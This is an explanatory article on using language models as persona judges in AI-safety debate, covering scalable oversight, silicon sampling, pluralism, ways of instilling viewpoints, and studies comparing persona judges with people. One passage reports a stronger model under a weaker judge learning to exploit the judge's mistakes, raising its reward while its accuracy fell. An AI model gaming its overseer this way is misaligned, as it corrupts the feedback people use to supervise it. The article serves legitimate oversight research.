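# Language models as debate judges representing particular moral and political viewpoints

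## What it means for a model to judge a debate from a viewpoint

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge can be a person but is often another language model, the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can tell that model to judge in character by giving it a persona, a description of a person or group that may list age, religion and politics or tell a whole life story. A model given a persona is called a persona judge, and the same model without one is a default judge. Several judges that read the same debate form a panel. Researchers hope that panels of persona judges can reflect the range of views on questions where people disagree about values and there is no answer key.

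### The debate game and its judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Developers train these systems partly on people's opinions of their output, which stops working when the output is too hard for those people to check. A flaw that nobody would find alone may still be easy to see once it is pointed out, so the proposal has a second system point out flaws in the first one's output.

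In the game, both systems see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's win is the other side's loss. A sample instruction to the judge reads "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that holds, honesty should be the winning strategy for a system that trains by debating copies of itself, and after training the system can answer questions without a debate.

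Whether it holds depends on the judge. In the paper's mathematical version the judge is a function *H* that takes the question *q* and the statements and returns 1 if the first debater wins. With one statement from each side, the first debater can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, when some opening statement *x* survives every possible reply *y*. A different *H* can mean a different winning statement, with the question and the debaters unchanged. The paper's own example shows this, although its purpose there is to show how short a debate can be. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob leads, until Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The passport is a matter of fact. The liking for warmth belongs to the judge, and a judge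 who hated heat would have leaned to Alaska from the start.

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge then decides. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a person faces one persuasive system and nobody contradicts it. All their judges were people, as were the debaters and consultants in the main experiment. The questions were about science-fiction stories, of which the judges could read only short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. When people argued, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, argued instead, the researchers found no difference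 between the two procedures.

Two details of that experiment matter for persona judges. The judge gave a probability for each answer at every turn, chose when to stop, and received the score

$$S = \log_2(p^*) - 0.05\,t,$$

where *p\** is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. A judge who continued twice and finished at 80% would score about −0.42, and a perfect score is zero. The formula needs a correct answer. It has no value for a question that lacks one. The other detail is the choice of invented stories, which left judges with almost no prior belief, meaning an opinion on the question before reading the debate: in 91% of debates they began between 45% and 55%. A persona works in the opposite direction, since it supplies the judge with beliefs and loyalties before anyone has argued anything.

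### Why models stand in for people

Human judges are slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues took from February to August 2023 to collect their sessions, with 19 participants. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models in place of human judges to cut costs and test more variations. It compared debate, consultancy and unaided answering on nine tasks, using roughly five million calls to language models. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only where the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge.

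Training takes far more verdicts than testing does. Irving and colleagues foresaw this and suggested that a model could learn to predict human verdicts and then judge most debates itself. They also suggested checking such a model by having it and a person judge the same debate and comparing their verdicts.

Another reason to use models as judges is that a developer training a new system already has the previous one, which is weaker but cheap to run and familiar. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, simulated this arrangement by having a weaker model judge a stronger one on mathematics problems throughout training. When the stronger model presented its solutions unopposed, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this.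 The researchers chose mathematics because they could check the answers, but they list subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight.

Replacing a human judge with a model can make judgments worse even when the model has no persona. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges outperformed model judges under every procedure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate corrected people's mistakes but mostly failed to correct those of weaker models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) suspected that models have had little practice at judging debates because their training favours answering questions directly.

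In all of these experiments, the model replaces a person's competence as a judge. Any careful reader could judge a debate about a short story, so it makes little difference which reader the model stands in for, but the choice of person does matter when the question depends on values.

### A question without an answer key

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill adults end their lives. The first argues that people should be able to decide how their own lives end. The second argues that sick and dependent people will feel pressure to die so that they are no longer a burden. They spend several rounds on whether a review by two doctors would detect such pressure, and the first debater convinces every fair reader that it would.

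Suppose two persona judges read the transcript. One is a retired nurse, not religious, who thinks a patient's own wishes should come first. Her only worry was coercion, and the debate has removed it, so she decides for the law. The other is a devout Muslim student who holds that life is a trust from God and that nobody may choose to end it. He accepts everything the first debater showed about the doctors but decides against the law, because his objection never depended on coercion. Neither judge has misread the debate, and more rounds about safeguards would not make them agree.

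When a debate has only one judge, the verdict depends on who the judge is. If the verdict also serves as a training signal, the system is trained to satisfy that judge's values, and nothing in the signal separates those values from the truth. Leaving out the persona does not help much, because a default judge probably also has a viewpoint, and one that nobody chose. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, cite several measurements in which language models leaned towards the views of white, male, liberal and wealthy Americans.

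*AI safety via debate*, the founding paper, left this problem open. It asked whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments and called for experiments on value judgments. It also suggested reducing bias by taking a majority vote of several judges. That makes sense when judges make independent errors about a fact, because the errors tend to cancel, but the disagreement between the nurse and the student does not come from such errors. Eight years later, Irving co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. The paper lists "plural and contested values" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

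### Silicon samples

The idea that a description can make a model answer like a member of some group comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the recorded traits of thousands of respondents to American surveys into short first-person backstories, one per respondent. A backstory might say that the speaker is conservative, a strong Republican, white, male and young. The text then stopped partway through a survey answer, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, completed it. This produced one "silicon subject" for each human respondent. A set of such answers, used in place of a sample of people, is called a silicon sample.

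The reasoning was that a model trained on the writing of many kinds of people has learned many patterns of opinion, and that the backstory selects among them. In symbols, if *V* is a vote and *B* a backstory, then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

The model estimates how someone with a given background votes. The researcher uses a representative survey to find how common each background is, because the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of the country. Similarly, someone chooses the members of a panel of persona judges, and the model generates each member's vote.

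Simulated answers matched real ones on American politics closely enough that other researchers took up the method, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes extensive use of silicon samples in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing. Judging a debate as a persona requires more of a model than reporting that persona's opinions, because the model has to read an argument and respond to it as the person would. A model could get someone's opinions right and still be wrong about what would change that person's mind.

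### One person, a typical member, or the whole group

Argyle and colleagues claimed to reproduce the distribution of answers in a group, and warned that their result did not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. A persona judge might be meant to simulate a group, an individual, or something in between, and it is easy to switch between these aims without noticing.

Suppose that after reading the debate, 70% of students like the one described earlier would reject the assisted-dying law and 30% would accept it. If the judge represents one real student, the right verdict is whatever that student would decide, and a short list of traits is unlikely to be enough to predict that. A digital twin, a persona built from detailed data on one individual, aims to do so. If the judge represents the group's typical view, the right verdict is always to reject the law. If it represents the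 spread of views, only a set of verdicts can be right, with about 70 in 100 rejecting the law and 30 accepting it.

These aims call for different tests, which can rank the same judges in opposite orders. A judge that always rejects the law agrees with a randomly chosen student 70% of the time. A judge that rejects it at random in 70% of cases reproduces the group's 70–30 split, but agrees with a randomly chosen student only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Scoring persona judges by their agreement with individuals therefore favors the first judge, even though it never gives the minority's view.

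Current models tend towards that erasure when asked one question at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly describes a population's answers as dividing 70 to 30, but gives the same answer in all 200 attempts when asked to respond as one member of that population. So running one persona many times may reveal very little about disagreement within the group, which affects how to read vote shares. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues polled the judge eight times on each solution and used the average as the reward, so six votes out of eight counted as 0.75. Averaging smooths out noise on a mathematics problem, but nothing in the procedure supports reading 0.75 on the assisted-dying law as three quarters of some public.

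### Faithful and correct

Fidelity is how closely a persona's outputs match the judgments of the people it represents. On factual questions, making a judge more accurate can reduce its fidelity. If a group gets 60% of a set of true-or-false claims right, a perfectly faithful judge also gets 60% right, while a judge that gets every claim right matches the group on only 60% of them.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave persona judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. After debate, the personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the participants. The higher accuracy is useful for checking claims, but it is also a sign that the personas were not deciding as the participants do, which is a problem if they are meant to represent those people.

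Sorensen and colleagues offer a way to tell which standard applies. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Persona judges are most clearly useful when several answers are reasonable and none is correct. Real policy questions seldom fit this description completely, because moral questions often depend on factual ones, such as whether two doctors can detect coercion. If a group is wrong about such a fact, a judge that represents the group faithfully will carry the mistake into its moral verdict.

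A persona that matches people's survey answers may still not judge a debate as they would, because surveys record what people think before they hear the arguments, and a judge gives a verdict afterwards. If someone changes their mind during the debate, a persona that repeats their survey answer misrepresents their verdict. Personas should therefore be compared with real people who have read the same transcript, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

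### Three kinds of pluralism

"Reflecting a range of views" can itself mean several things, and Sorensen and colleagues separate three of them.

A model is *Overton-pluralistic* if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A panel aims for this when it reports its verdicts side by side, with the reasons for each, so that a reader learns why the nurse and the student disagree. The weakness of this approach is that it ignores how many people support each verdict, so a view with little support can look like half of an even dispute.

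*Steerable* pluralism is the ability to take on a given perspective faithfully when asked. Every persona judge, including a digital twin, attempts this. Some perspectives limit the verdict more than others. A strict ethical theory may allow only one faithful verdict on a dilemma, but a persona that names a population doesn't specify which member the judge should represent, and the members disagree.

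A model is *distributionally* pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. A designer aims for this by selecting a panel's personas in proportion to the public and treating their vote as an estimate of public opinion. Someone must choose which population to copy, and the way developers train models may make this kind of pluralism harder to achieve. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They measured the distance between the distributions of the models' answers and people's answers, where zero means the distributions are identical. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from Americans' survey answers grew from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance grew for nearly all the models they tested.

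A panel can rarely serve all three aims at once. In a ten-seat panel that mirrors the public, a view held by 3% of people will usually have no seat, while a panel built to show every reasonable view might give it one. If the panel must produce a single winner, its designer also needs a rule for weighing the members against each other. Sorensen and colleagues treat that case separately, as a jury in which each member scores an answer and a "welfare function" combines the scores into one number. The function may take the average or use only the least satisfied juror's score, and that choice could decide the outcome for the nurse and the student.

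## How a viewpoint is put into a judge

One way to make a language model judge as a person with a particular viewpoint would is to train it further on people's survey answers. A cheaper way is to leave the trained model as it is and steer it when it is used. Researchers usually do this by adding text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else, but they can also alter the model's internal calculations directly.

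### Attributes, labels and stated beliefs

The simplest input is a list of demographic attributes. For the nurse it might read: "You are a 68-year-old white woman from Ohio. You are a retired nurse and you are not religious." Such lists are easy to produce in bulk because surveys record these facts. Carro and colleagues made theirs by drawing one attribute at random from each of five categories: disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation. A list like this doesn't include the nurse's opinion on assisted dying, so the model has to guess it.

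An ideological or moral label, such as "You are a libertarian" or "You judge actions only by their effect on people's wellbeing," leaves the model less to infer because it bears more directly on the question. But the model still has to infer what a libertarian would think of a review by two doctors, and real libertarians could disagree about that.

An explicit statement of belief, such as "You believe that adults of sound mind may decide how their own lives end," removes most of the guessing. Carro and colleagues used this method for most of their model judges, giving each one a general belief and then a debate on a more specific topic. For example, a judge might be given the false belief that supersonic aircraft have never existed, then read a debate about American aviation policy in the 1970s. The system prompt told the judge to respond authentically from its belief and not to refuse.

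When asked for a verdict, the judge was also told to use only its belief and the arguments, to ignore its general knowledge, and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. This wording probably affects how stubborn the judge is, which a description of a person seldom specifies. Two researchers could give the same model the same description of a nurse and get different judges because only one of them told the judge it could change its mind.

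### Life stories and interviews

A backstory describes a person less directly. The nurse's backstory might begin, "I worked nights on a cancer ward for thirty-one years, and I still wake up at four." Researchers hope that a life story conveys values and temperament that no survey variable records.

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, produced about 10,000 such stories with language models. Their method, called Anthology, writes the stories first and works out afterwards whom they describe. A model receives an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" and writes a life story in reply. Since the story may never mention age or income, the model then answers demographic questions in character, several times over, which gives a probability for each trait. Finally, the researchers match stories to real survey respondents.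 The score for respondent *i* and story *j* is

$$w_{ij} = \prod_{l} P(d_{jl} = t_{il}),$$

where *t* is the respondent's actual trait, *d* is the trait that the story's character reports, and the product runs over all the traits. If a character answers "woman" 90% of the time and "over 65" 80% of the time, the story scores 0.72 for a woman over 65. The chosen story goes in front of the survey questions, along with the respondent's real demographics.

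The benefit was fairly small. Moon and colleagues tested the method on three American surveys using the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. With Meta's Llama 3 70B, the better of their two matching methods gave distances of 0.227, 0.313 and 0.288. A plain biography listing the same demographic traits gave 0.254, 0.348 and 0.296, so the backstories cut the distance by between 3% and 11%. For comparison, two random halves of the human sample differed by less than 0.1 in each survey. The 18% improvement that the paper highlights matches a different comparison, between well-matched backstories and backstories assigned at random. On a second model, Mixtral, the plain biography came closer to the human answers than these backstories did on two of the three surveys.

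The models that take on a backstory most readily may also be awkward judges. Moon and colleagues used base models, which have not yet had assistant training. They found assistants "completely unsuitable" for writing backstories because the stories came out short and evasive, and they report that assistants given a backstory still act only in positive and helpful ways. But a judge has to follow instructions, read a long transcript and return a verdict in a fixed format, and assistant training is meant to teach models to do this.

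An interview or survey history records what the person has already said. The nurse's might include her answer when asked whether she trusts doctors to follow safeguards: "Mostly, but I have seen families lean on a patient." In this literature, an "interview" is sometimes only the demographic list written as questions and answers. In other work, a model generates the whole interview, as in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), which extended Anthology's single request into a long series of questions. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) used a similar procedure. The model is given all its earlier answers each time it writes a new one, which helps keep the character consistent, and a second model rejects poor answers.

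An interview with a real person can improve accuracy because it contains facts about that person that a model could not have known. An invented interview only adds more of what the model already associates with such people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that researchers' current improvised methods of generating personas with models lead to systematic biases in the results.

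### Changing the model's activations

A researcher can also give a judge a persona without describing it in the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A role or character trait can correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, known as a persona vector. To find one for the nurse, a researcher could ask fifty questions of a model told to play a retired nurse, ask the same questions of the model without a role, average the activations in each case and subtract one average from the other. The researcher then applies the resulting vector while the model reads the debate.

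Carro and colleagues did this with three small open models, using a procedure called persona capping that they took from Lu and colleagues (2026). At each of eight consecutive layers, it replaces the activations **h** by

$$\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here **v** is the persona vector, scaled to length one, and ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ measures how strongly the activations point in its direction. If that strength is above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Despite its name, capping therefore sets a lower limit, which keeps the model from falling too far out of character. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the strengths recorded while the model was playing the persona.

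The vectors reflect the researchers' guesses about people. Carro and colleagues wanted one vector for judges with true beliefs about science and technology and another for judges with false ones, so they chose ten personas for each. The ten for true beliefs include a physicist, an astronomer and an atheist biologist. Of the ten for false beliefs, six have "religious" or "Christian" in their names. This may do no harm in an experiment that only needs some judges to start with false beliefs. But if the second vector were used to represent religious people, it would build a stereotype into the judge that nobody could see by reading the prompt.

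### How well these methods instil a belief

To compare capping with prompting, Carro and colleagues checked whether each judge, before reading the debate, picked the specific claim that fitted its assigned general belief. They call the share of judges that did so "alignment". Half the assigned beliefs were true and half were false, and any answer would fit one of the two, so a model that ignored its assignment would score 50%. The figures below are averages over the three models, versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with four to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

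| Method | Mean alignment |
|---|---|
| Capping alone | 58.0% |
| Belief prompt and capping | 75.6% |
| Belief prompt alone | 76.3% |
| Belief prompt and demographic persona | 77.9% |
| All three | 79.0% |

The combination of all three methods ranked first, but the four methods that include a belief prompt did not differ significantly from one another. The only clear difference was between those four and capping alone. One sentence stating the belief produced nearly all of the effect, and the best combination varied by model.

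Capping alone also failed. In Llama and Qwen it barely produced false beliefs, with alignment of 34% and 37% among the judges meant to hold them. In Gemma, 77% of those judges gave the intended false answer, but the judges meant to hold true beliefs picked the true claim less often (61.5%) than Gemma did with no intervention (72.3%). The procedure seems to have damaged Gemma's knowledge in general, which can be mistaken for success when the target belief is false.

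The experiment did not test the demographic persona without a belief prompt, so it cannot show the effect of demographics alone. It also drew the demographic attributes at random, regardless of the belief, so the small gain from adding them is weak evidence of how much a persona would help if its background matched its beliefs.

Larger commercial models took on beliefs more readily. With the belief prompt alone, alignment ranged from 85% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the human participants, general and specific beliefs matched only 67% of the time, because people often hold a broad opinion without accepting everything that seems to follow from it. A judge whose beliefs are all consistent is easier to use in an experiment, but it is more consistent than the people it might represent.

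### Which parts of a profile do the work

If a judge receives eight facts about a person, some may make no difference. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* by deleting parts of the profile and measuring how far the model's answers moved away from people's answers.

Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *P*(*o*) be the share of people who choose option *o*, let *Q*(*o*) be the share of simulated respondents who do, and let *M* be the average of the two distributions. Then

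$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12 \sum_o P(o)\log_2\frac{P(o)}{M(o)} + \tfrac12 \sum_o Q(o)\log_2\frac{Q(o)}{M(o)}.$$

Each sum measures how far one distribution lies from the average, and the divergence is the mean of the two sums. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For example, on a question with two options, if people divide 70–30 and the model divides 60–40, the divergence is about 0.008. If the model divides 95–5 instead, it is about 0.085. If people divide 80–20 and the model divides 20–80, it is about 0.28.

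Chapala and colleagues took ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, on subjects such as gun regulation, refugees and gay marriage. They created 5,441 profiles, as many as there were human respondents, and put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. A full profile gave race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, interest in politics and whether the person discusses politics. With full profiles, the average divergence from the human answers was 0.090. It was 0.098 without ideology, 0.186 without ideology and party, and 0.265 with no profile.

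The two political attributes, ideology and party, therefore account for slightly more than half of the improvement from the profile, and the other six account for the rest. But when the researchers examined the attributes one at a time, only those two did much to reproduce the differences between real groups. The gain from each of the others was at least roughly ten times smaller. Telling the model that a respondent was 68 or a woman did little to make its answers resemble those of 68-year-olds or women in particular.

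Ideology probably looks unimportant in the first deletion because the profile still included party. The researchers did not report the effect of removing only party, so the figures do not show which of the two matters more. The questions were also about American politics, where one would expect party to dominate. On assisted dying, the student's religion might matter far more than church attendance did here. Even with the full profile, the error is about as large as reporting a 70–30 split as 95–5.

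### How much a profile could ever explain

A demographic prompt can help only to the extent that demographics predict what people think. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured that limit in people before testing any model. They used ten datasets in which people had rated short texts, mostly from social media, for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. In a regression, the raters' recorded traits, which in some datasets included attitudes and habits as well as demographics, explained at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings. Differences between the texts explained far more, and a large part of the variation was explained by neither. For comparison, a fuller set of traits explained 72% of the variation in Americans' presidential votes in 2012.

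Hu and Collier then gave the traits to models. This improved the models' predictions of individual ratings only modestly, and mostly where raters disagreed often but by small amounts. On election-survey questions, the models predicted better when the traits explained more of the variation in people's answers. Tulu 2 70B, one of the best models, captured 81% of the variation that a regression fitted to the human answers could explain. Where traits explained less than a tenth of the variation, the models' predictions often explained none of it.

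The models in that study are long out of date, so the 81% is little evidence about current ones. The 10.6% describes people, so a better model can't raise it, though richer information about each person could. Hu and Collier suggest that the unexplained variation may come partly from moral and political beliefs that the datasets did not record. That is a reason to give a judge the nurse's beliefs as well as her age.

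It is unclear whether judging a debate is more like rating a text, where demographics predict little, or more like voting, where they predict more. Deciding who argued better is much like rating a text, but deciding whether the law should allow assisted dying is closer to voting. A researcher who has some human verdicts can find out by regressing them on the judges' demographics before paying for thousands of persona judgments.

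Models can exaggerate how much a demographic attribute shapes people's views. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that people's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in answers from models playing those people. A demographic prompt can therefore have a large effect on a judge even when the attribute has almost no effect on real people, so researchers cannot validate a persona by showing that it changes the verdict.

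### Whether longer personas help

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested whether fuller persona descriptions lead models to give more varied opinions. Yao described the same 20 people at four lengths and put 100 open-ended questions to seven models. The shortest description was a single sentence naming an occupation. The next added name, age, race, gender and location. The third added education, income, marital status, religion and politics, for about 60 words in all, and the longest added a life story of about 150 words. Yao then extracted the separate opinions from each answer and measured how different they were from one another.

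On most models, the one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in diversity. Adding basic demographics did not reliably increase diversity further, and reduced it on three of the seven models. The third level added almost nothing, and the life story recovered a little of the diversity. Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a wide range of associations, while combining demographic attributes may push the model towards a stereotype.

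Adding personas widened the range of opinions more than making each persona longer. When Yao divided the 20 people at random into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion found in one group were missing from another, compared with about 30% from sampling alone. For a panel meant to show every reasonable view, adding members seems a better use of effort than lengthening their biographies.

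However, Yao did not compare the opinions with those of real people, so a panel's views could be diverse without matching those of the people described. Moon and colleagues did make that comparison, and their much longer backstories brought the small and uneven gains described above. Neither study supports the assumption that detail generally improves a persona. A detail is likely to help when it is relevant to the question, as party is to gun regulation. On assisted dying, the nurse's thirty-one years on a cancer ward may be relevant in a way that her marital status is not.

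### Wording, format and choice of model

Prompts that describe the same person in different words can produce different judges. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed prompts from 47 papers and identified two choices that researchers often make without comment. The first is how to assign the role, which can be done directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through interview-style questions and answers. The second is how to signal the group, which can be done in ordinary words, as a form with labelled categories, or through a name such as "Ms. Hernandez". They tested all nine combinations on five open models. The interview format and the names led to fewer stereotypes and brought survey answers closer to those of the real groups.

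Hu and Collier found almost no effect when they reordered or paraphrased the traits in their prompts. This is compatible with the result from Lutz and colleagues, who switched between formats, because Hu and Collier only reworded a single format. A name can suggest someone's ethnicity and gender, but not that they are a utilitarian or oppose assisted dying.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, where the persona describes the user asking for help and the model plays no role. They signalled the user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, including names, explicit statements and earlier conversations, and collected more than ten million responses from seven models. Average results correlated strongly across the six methods, but differences between groups varied with the method and tended to be larger with explicit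 statements. If persona judges behave similarly, a disagreement between the student and the nurse could depend on how the prompt introduced them. Running the same debate with several versions of each prompt would test this.

Small changes to the question also affect how closely a model matches human answers, and the effects depend on the model. When Chapala and colleagues asked what "this respondent" would think instead of addressing the model as "you", Llama 3.1 8B's divergence from human answers fell by 0.039 on average, but the larger Llama 3.1 70B showed no reliable improvement. They also tried a preamble that asked for sincere answers and promised not to judge them, which is a standard technique with human respondents. It increased GPT-4.1-mini's divergence by 0.043.

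Bigger models are not reliably better at simulating personas. In the comparison by Lutz and colleagues, the best simulations came from OLMo 2 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters as the largest model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B. Chapala and colleagues also found no simple relation with size, but the choice of model made a large difference. With full profiles and the original questions, the average divergence was 0.090 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.142 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.180 for Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the same personas from GPT-4.1-mini to Llama 3.1 8B worsened the divergence about as much as deleting their ideology and party.

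## How persona judges respond to arguments

A persona prompt can change a judge's answer before the debate begins. Two experiments provide direct evidence on whether the judge then weighs the debaters' arguments as a real person with that viewpoint would. Both used factual claims, so the researchers could score every verdict as right or wrong. The results look contradictory. Judges with personas outperformed people in one experiment, but in the other, most judges with false beliefs still gave the false answer after the debate.

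### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream beliefs, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The experiment used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness.

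In each session the judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then read three rounds of argument and could question the AI systems between rounds. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for opposite answers, and in a consultancy session one copy argued alone. The systems could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false answer, but the judge saw only what the systems wrote. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

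Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges and sceptics gained about equally from debate. Mainstream judges went from 64.2% to 71.1% and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%, so sceptics were almost as accurate both before and after. A person's general opinion of masks and vaccines was evidently a poor predictor of whether they would recognise a specific claim as true, which limits what a persona built from such opinions could predict.

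The groups differed in how they responded to a single advisor. In consultancy sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, sceptics kept the right answer 61% of the time and mainstream judges 40%. The subgroups are small (64 and 76 sessions), but a faithful persona would have to reproduce this kind of difference, and the paper does not report whether the personas did.

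The way participants were recruited weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from better or more practised judges. Changes within sessions are more reliable evidence because they compare each verdict with the same person's first answer.

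The researchers then had GPT-4o judge the claims. For each person, they wrote a system prompt listing the person's age, gender, politics, income, religion and a few other traits, followed by their yes-or-no answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19. After debate, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time, or 77.3% when the debaters did not know the persona. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people.

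In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Rahman and colleagues keep those accuracy figures, add human judgments of claims about climate change, and report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two topics. In the earlier version, only models judged the climate claims, of which 146 were true and 37 false. A judge that always answered "true" would have scored 80%, so high accuracy on that set is weak evidence that a judge can tell true claims from false ones.

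### Why the personas may have scored higher

The two prompts differed in more than the persona, so the experiment cannot show that a viewpoint makes a model a better judge. The default prompt described GPT-4o as an expert judge that should consider how well the debaters used their sources. Under the stricter rules of the persona prompt, the judge could count evidence as verified only if it came with a link, had to challenge any claim without a proper citation, and had to note important claims that lacked evidence before deciding. It also had to state its confidence. Any of these instructions could make a judge more careful. A fair comparison would keep the longer prompt and delete only the persona, but Rahman and colleagues do not report one.

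The sample transcripts also give little sign that the persona changed how the judge approached an argument. One sceptical persona, judging a claim about coronaviruses in pangolins, asked the debaters about the "typical thresholds used in virology" for genetic similarity. When a consultant argued that air conditioning does not carry the virus, a human sceptic replied "that is good to hear, i think the spread of covid was over rated" and then changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. The personas' manner is unsurprising because the prompt had asked them for "an analytical and objective tone". A handful of transcripts, some from debates and some from consultancy, is not enough to measure the difference, but they help show how a persona could be more accurate than the person it copies.

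### How often personas and people agreed

How often a persona judge agrees with the person it represents is better evidence of its fidelity than how often it is correct. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each claim a person had judged, after the same debate or consultancy, and counted how often its verdict matched the person's.

| Procedure | GPT-4o without persona | GPT-4o with persona |
|---|---|---|
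| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

After debate, giving the judge a persona did not improve its results, even for sceptics, the group with whom one would most expect the default judge to fail. The default judge matched sceptics in 70.4% of debates and the sceptical personas matched them in 64.8%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The paper tests these rates against 50%, the agreement one would expect if the judge guessed. That is too low a bar for two judges who are both usually right. A more suitable baseline, which the paper does not calculate, follows from their accuracies. On a true-or-false claim, two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If a person is right with probability *p*, a model is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

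$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Accuracy alone would lead persona judges to agree with people about 61% of the time (0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215), and the default judge, which has no persona, about 58% of the time (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302). The persona judges' actual agreement was 66.1%, about 5 points above their baseline, while the default judge's was 67.9%, about 10 points above its own. Relative to these baselines, the default judge resembled people more.

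This calculation assumes that all claims are equally hard and that the published accuracies apply to the runs used to measure agreement. The first assumption is surely false, because some claims are easier for everyone, and easy claims push agreement above the baseline even if the judge has nothing in common with the person. The excess is therefore a generous estimate of fidelity. The margin of error on each agreement rate is also at least four points either way, so the default judge's lead is uncertain, but the figures don't show any gain from the persona.

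In the debate sessions, people kept their first answer about 74% of the time, so predicting that nobody would change their mind would have matched the final verdicts more often than either version of GPT-4o did. The comparison is a little unfair to the persona judges, which were given each person's general beliefs but not their first answer. It does suggest that giving the judges that answer would help them match people's final verdicts.

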